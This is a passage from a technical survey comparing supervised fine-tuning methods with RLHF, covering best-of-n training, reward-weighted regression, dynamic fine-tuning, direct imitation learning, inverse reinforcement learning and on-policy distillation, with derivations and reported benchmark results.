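Supervised training can come close to reinforcement learning, and sometimes beat it, but most successful changes add something RLHF already has, such as fresh samples, a reward or rejected responses. A few methods change only the loss, and their best results come from math problems. Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020), in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*, suggest that the two are hard to separate because reinforcement learning can itself be seen as supervised learning on data that the algorithm keeps improving.

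### Training on the model's best samples

The simplest change is to keep the SFT loss but replace the training text. Best-of-n fine-tuning, or expert iteration, trains the model on those of its own samples that a reward model scores highest. RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) repeats this with new samples. ReST (reinforced self-training) generates a large batch, fine-tunes several times on the responses above a score threshold that rises each time, and then generates another batch.

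With a pass-or-fail reward, this kind of SFT is a form of reinforcement learning. Suppose the model writes $N$ responses, $N_+$ of them pass a check and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The failures drop out of the REINFORCE update, which leaves

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} r_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) = -\frac{N_+}{N}\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)$$

where the SFT loss covers only the responses that passed. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) derives this identity. A REINFORCE step is therefore an SFT step on the passing samples with a smaller learning rate. The identity holds only while the samples come from the current model, so a long run of SFT on one batch gradually stops being reinforcement learning. Still, it is hard to blame the SFT loss itself when the same loss, on fresh and filtered text, gives the reinforcement learning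 update.

One round of best-of-n can multiply a response's probability by at most $n$, but further rounds can raise it beyond that limit. The table continues the three-response example with $n = 2$. In each round, the latest model generates new pairs of responses, the same imperfect judge picks the winners, and SFT fits the winners perfectly.

| Round | A (excellent) | B (acceptable) | C (bad) | Average reward |
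|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 55% | 40% | −0.65 |
| 1 | 9% | 69% | 21% | −0.14 |
| 2 | 17% | 75% | 8% | 0.36 |
| 3 | 30% | 67% | 2% | 0.87 |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 0.4% | 1.48 |
| 5 | 72% | 28% | 0.05% | 2.17 |
| RLHF optimum, β = 1 | 62% | 34% | 3% | 1.81 |

The fifth round passes RLHF's 62% using only the SFT loss on winning responses, but every round needs new judgments from people or a reward model.

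More rounds would push A toward 100%. As a safeguard, Ferbach and colleagues study mixing text from the original model into every round. In the example, if half of the training text always comes from the original model, A levels off at about 20% no matter how many rounds follow. This prevents the collapse but loses most of the improvement.

In AlpacaFarm, a single round of training on the model's best samples closed about half of the gap between SFT on preferred responses and PPO. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found something similar in math in *On the Generalization of SFT*. They had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B write four solutions to each of 100,000 problems and kept the correct ones, about 140,000. SFT on these raised the model's average score on five math tests from 15.9 to 24.0, compared with 18.0 for SFT on 100,000 solutions from a standard dataset and 32.0 for GRPO. Training on the model's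 own correct solutions instead of the standard ones therefore closed roughly 40% of the gap between SFT and GRPO.

Both results support the view that the source of the training text matters a great deal. Part of the remaining gap may come from problems the model rarely solves. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, four attempts produce a correct solution only about 4% of the time, so one round of filtering leaves out most of the hardest problems.

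### Weighting responses by their reward

Instead of discarding responses, reward-weighted regression gives each one a weight in the SFT loss. With responses from the reference model and weights of $e^{r/\beta}$, the loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = -Z(x)\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

For each prompt, the right-hand side is ordinary SFT on the RLHF optimum. Perfect training therefore minimizes the forward KL and reaches the same policy as perfect RLHF. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses this framework to connect SFT with reinforcement learning.

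The weakness of this weighting is that a few responses can carry most of the total weight. With $\beta = 1$, the weights in the three-response example are about 20 for A, 1 for B and 0.14 for C. By a standard measure of effective sample size, 100 weighted responses are then equivalent to only about 12 unweighted ones. The imbalance can be far worse with real text, because the best responses are much rarer than one in twenty. This is probably one reason reward-weighted regression did better with fresh samples in Tajwar and colleagues' experiments. As the policy improves, good responses become common and no longer need extreme weights.

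Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, look at SFT on data that someone has already filtered for success. They show that it maximizes a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. For a reward $R$ of 0 or 1, such a bound follows from the inequality $u \ge 1 + \log u$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,R\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[R\left(1 + \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)\right]$$

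Training can change only one part of the right side, the log-likelihood of the successful responses, which SFT maximizes. The bound is exact when the policy equals the reference model and loosens as the policy moves away. If only A counts as a success, a policy that produces A 62% of the time has an expected reward of 0.62, but the bound is only 0.18.

Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound with importance weights, which give more influence to responses that have become more likely since training began. They report that their model scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, solving about 20 of the competition's 30 problems. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested the same method in its own setup and got 17.6% on the same competition, so the 66.7% is weak evidence of how well the method works unless readers also know the starting model and data.

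If a model can fit the successful responses perfectly, plain SFT already achieves the maximum reward, so a tighter bound can help only when the fit is imperfect. A tighter bound also can't correct a bad filter, such as one that keeps the better of two bad responses.

### Rescaling the SFT gradient

Wu, Zhou and colleagues also changed the loss without adding a reward or new text. They start by rewriting the SFT gradient for a reference response $y^*$ as an average over the model's own responses:

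$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The gradient of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) looks like that of reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for reproducing the reference response exactly, divided by the probability of doing so. "On the Generalization of SFT: A Reinforcement Learning Perspective with Reward Rectification" attributes SFT's weak generalization to this division, which makes the implied reward very large when the reference response is unlikely. The paper's method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), cancels the division by multiplying each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token.

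The diagnosis behind DFT is less convincing than the method. An unlikely response has an enormous implied reward, but the model would also almost never sample it, and the two effects cancel in the average. For a token with probability $p$, SFT pushes up its logit with strength $1 - p$, which never exceeds 1. DFT pushes it up with strength $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.5$ the strengths are 0.5 for SFT and 0.25 for DFT, but at $p = 0.01$ they are 0.99 and about 0.01. In practice, DFT differs from SFT by nearly ignoring tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

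This makes DFT mode-seeking. Multiplying the gradient of $\log p$ by $p$ gives the gradient of $p$, so DFT maximizes the average probability of the reference tokens. If the data continue a sentence one way 60% of the time and another 40%, SFT learns those proportions, while the DFT optimum puts all its probability on the more common continuation.

With the standard math dataset as training data, SFT scored 18.0 and DFT scored 31.6, almost the same as GRPO. When trained on the model's own correct solutions, DFT scored 35.4 and beat GRPO. Wu, Zhou and colleagues also tried something close to preferred-response fine-tuning. They trained models on the highest-rated UltraFeedback response to each of 10,000 prompts and tested them on programming. SFT lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score on HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, from 62.2 to 54.9, while DFT raised it to 67.7.

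DFT gives the most direct support of any remedy here to the idea that SFT spreads probability too widely, since it changes neither the text nor the source of feedback. But in the math tests, answers were sampled at temperature 1, where a more concentrated model makes fewer random errors. A lower temperature might have produced some of the same gain without any training.

DFT also does badly when the model has something new to learn. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. A fact that is new to the model consists of tokens to which it assigns low probability, and DFT hardly trains on those. The same problem would arise with rare good responses. In the three-response example, perfect DFT on the winners would produce only B, the most common winner, eliminating the excellent response along with the bad one.

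Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility-Aware Dynamic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, go further and reduce the weight of whole examples to which the model assigns low probability. An example whose average loss is one standard deviation above the batch mean gets 37% of the normal weight. Later in training, the model's own answers can replace some of the least compatible examples. They report better math scores than either SFT or DFT, which supports the idea that a mismatch between the text and the model is harmful. Like loss truncation, though, the method can reduce the influence of an excellent response because it is unusual.

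### Imitating with the reverse KL

Xiao and colleagues reverse the direction of the KL explicitly. Their method, direct imitation learning (DIL), aims to minimize $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{chosen}})$, the reverse KL to the distribution of preferred responses. Nobody knows the probabilities under $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$, so they work with the ratio $\rho = \pi_{\text{chosen}}/\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

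$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{chosen}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\log \rho] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This is the RLHF objective with $\beta = 1$ and $\log \rho$ as the reward. At its optimum, $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ equals $\rho$, so one can train the policy by fitting its own ratio, $\rho_\theta = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, to the true one. With a least-squares fit,

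$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\rho_\theta - \rho)^2\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\rho_\theta^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{chosen}}}\big[\rho_\theta\big] + \text{constant}$$

The unknown $\rho$ disappears because averaging $\rho\,\rho_\theta$ over reference responses is the same as averaging $\rho_\theta$ over preferred ones. Xiao and colleagues then use the rejected responses in place of samples from the reference model, which gives the DIL loss:

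$$L_{\text{DIL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\rho_\theta(y_w) + \tfrac12\,\rho_\theta(y_l)^2\big]$$

DPO comes from estimating the same ratio with a classification task instead of a least-squares fit. The model learns to tell which of two responses came from the preferred distribution and which from the reference model. With $\beta = 1$, the loss for this task is the DPO loss.

DIL beat DPO in most of Xiao and colleagues' tests, and it lowered the likelihood of preferred responses less than DPO did. DIL uses rejected responses in place of reference samples, which makes the loss practical but also changes where training ends. With true reference samples, perfect training would end at $\pi_{\text{chosen}}$, as perfect SFT does, and A would get 9% in the three-response example. With rejected responses, the minimum of the DIL loss gives A 57%, B 43% and C 0%. A's 57% is close to the 62% it gets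 under RLHF, and the whole increase from 9% comes from using rejected responses.

One of the paper's own variants makes the same point. It uses another way of fitting the ratio, and its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \rho_\theta(y_w) + \rho_\theta(y_l)\big]$$

The left part is the ordinary SFT loss, up to a constant, and the right part penalizes rejected responses. If those responses were true reference samples, the penalty would always average 1 and the method would be plain SFT. This variant scored higher than the least-squares version in six of eight benchmark results across two models. DIL's success is therefore better evidence for the value of rejected responses than for the value of the reverse KL.

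### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Sometimes developers have good responses but no rejected ones. Inverse reinforcement learning uses such demonstrations to infer a reward and then trains the policy on that reward. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes a version based on a discriminator, a network that estimates the probability $D(y)$ that a response is a demonstration and not the model's own output. For a perfect discriminator,

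$$\log D(y) - \log\big(1 - D(y)\big) = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{demo}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}$$

A discriminator can estimate the log ratio of a response's probability under the preferred data to its probability under the model. The average of this log ratio over the model's own responses is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, so the log ratio can serve as a reward for training the model. The discriminator needs retraining as the model changes, which takes a lot of compute and is often unstable.

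Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, tried a version that needs less computation, using GPT-4's responses to prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. A discriminator trained to tell GPT-4's responses from a small model's can succeed by detecting GPT-4's style, which is a poor measure of quality. So they first fine-tuned the small model on GPT-4's responses, then trained the reward model to tell the small model's outputs after fine-tuning from its outputs before. They then used the reward model to select the highest-scoring of several responses from the fine-tuned model.

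GPT-4 judged the results:

| Best-of-n with the demonstration-based reward, compared with | Harmless: win / loss | Helpful: win / loss |
|---|---|---|
| The SFT model alone | 68% / 18% | 93% / 3% |
| Best-of-n with a reward from human preferences | 42% / 23% | 32% / 38% |

The reward model was trained without human comparisons, yet it did about as well as one trained on them. In the same study, SFT on the preferred responses from the original dataset improved results negligibly. But the models were small (GPT-2 for the harmless task and Gemma 2B for the helpful one), and GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results. Best-of-n also requires more computation per answer than generating a single response from the SFT model.

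A perfect reward model of this kind would learn how much more likely fine-tuning had made each response. Selecting responses by that reward pushes the model further in the direction SFT moved it. This can help if SFT moved it the right way but not far enough.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) alternate between training a reward model and training the policy. They look for the reward whose optimal policy makes the demonstrations most likely. Each reward update raises the scores of demonstrations and lowers those of the model's latest responses, and the policy then trains on the updated reward. They report better results than SFT with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries and with Mistral 7B on general dialogue. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* also argues for learning a reward model during the SFT stage.

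With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward, the method of Zeng, Liu and colleagues would converge to the distribution of the demonstrations, as SFT would, so a different target can't explain its advantage. Two possible explanations remain, and both also apply to RLHF. The first is that the model trains on its own samples. The second, which *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proposes, is that a reward may be easier to learn than a policy. These experiments don't separate the effects of the two.

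### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation has the student write responses while a teacher model scores every token. The usual score for a token is

$$\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

so the student learns to avoid tokens that it likes more than the teacher does. Averaged over the student's text, the objective is the reverse KL. The student gets feedback on each token, whereas reinforcement learning usually provides one score for a whole response.

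An Alignment Forum post, *Why do we need RLHF*, cites better instruction-following after training on self-generated text as possible evidence for exposure bias. But this kind of training, called on-policy distillation, also adds a teacher's detailed feedback and usually changes the direction of the KL divergence. Luong and colleagues varied the KL direction and the source of the text separately, and found that the direction mattered more for their Llama models.

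Detailed feedback should reduce the compute needed for learning, and *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports matching reinforcement learning on reasoning tests with a fraction of the compute. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* by counting the arithmetic operations in training. For a student with $N_s$ parameters and a teacher with $N_t$, GRPO uses about $10N_s$ operations per generated token, and distillation uses $10N_s + 2N_t$. With a 4-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, distillation therefore uses 2.6 times as many operations per token as GRPO.

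When the teacher was a separately trained model, GRPO usually did better than distillation. On programming problems, a 4B student reached 46.4% with GRPO after 0.6 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ operations). Distillation from an 8B teacher peaked at 36.7% after 45.7 exaFLOPs, and distillation from a 32B teacher did even worse. The students' responses also tended to grow until they reached the length limit.

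Liu and colleagues chose math problems that should have favored distillation, because a 1.7B student had failed them in all 32 attempts while a 4B teacher solved them more than 60% of the time. GRPO still did better on new problems of the same kind. Distillation did better only when they sampled a single response per prompt, and only in math, not in programming.

The result changed when the teacher was a copy of the student that had already been trained with GRPO. The student then matched its teacher's 33.9% on math using 0.2 exaFLOPs, about a fiftieth of the 10.1 that GRPO had needed. This is probably because the teacher's preferred tokens overlap heavily with the student's, so its feedback applies to text the student writes. Fresh samples and detailed feedback were evidently not enough when the teacher was too different from the student.

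The factor of 50 leaves out the computation used to train the teacher. This kind of distillation has little use for a single subject, since the developers already have the GRPO model, but it is useful for combining several specialists. Liu and colleagues trained one model on math and another on programming, using 10.7 exaFLOPs in total, and then used another 0.55 to merge their abilities into one student. The whole process reached the same score as GRPO on both subjects together with 42% less computation. The imitation stage took little computation because reinforcement learning had already produced the policies to imitate.
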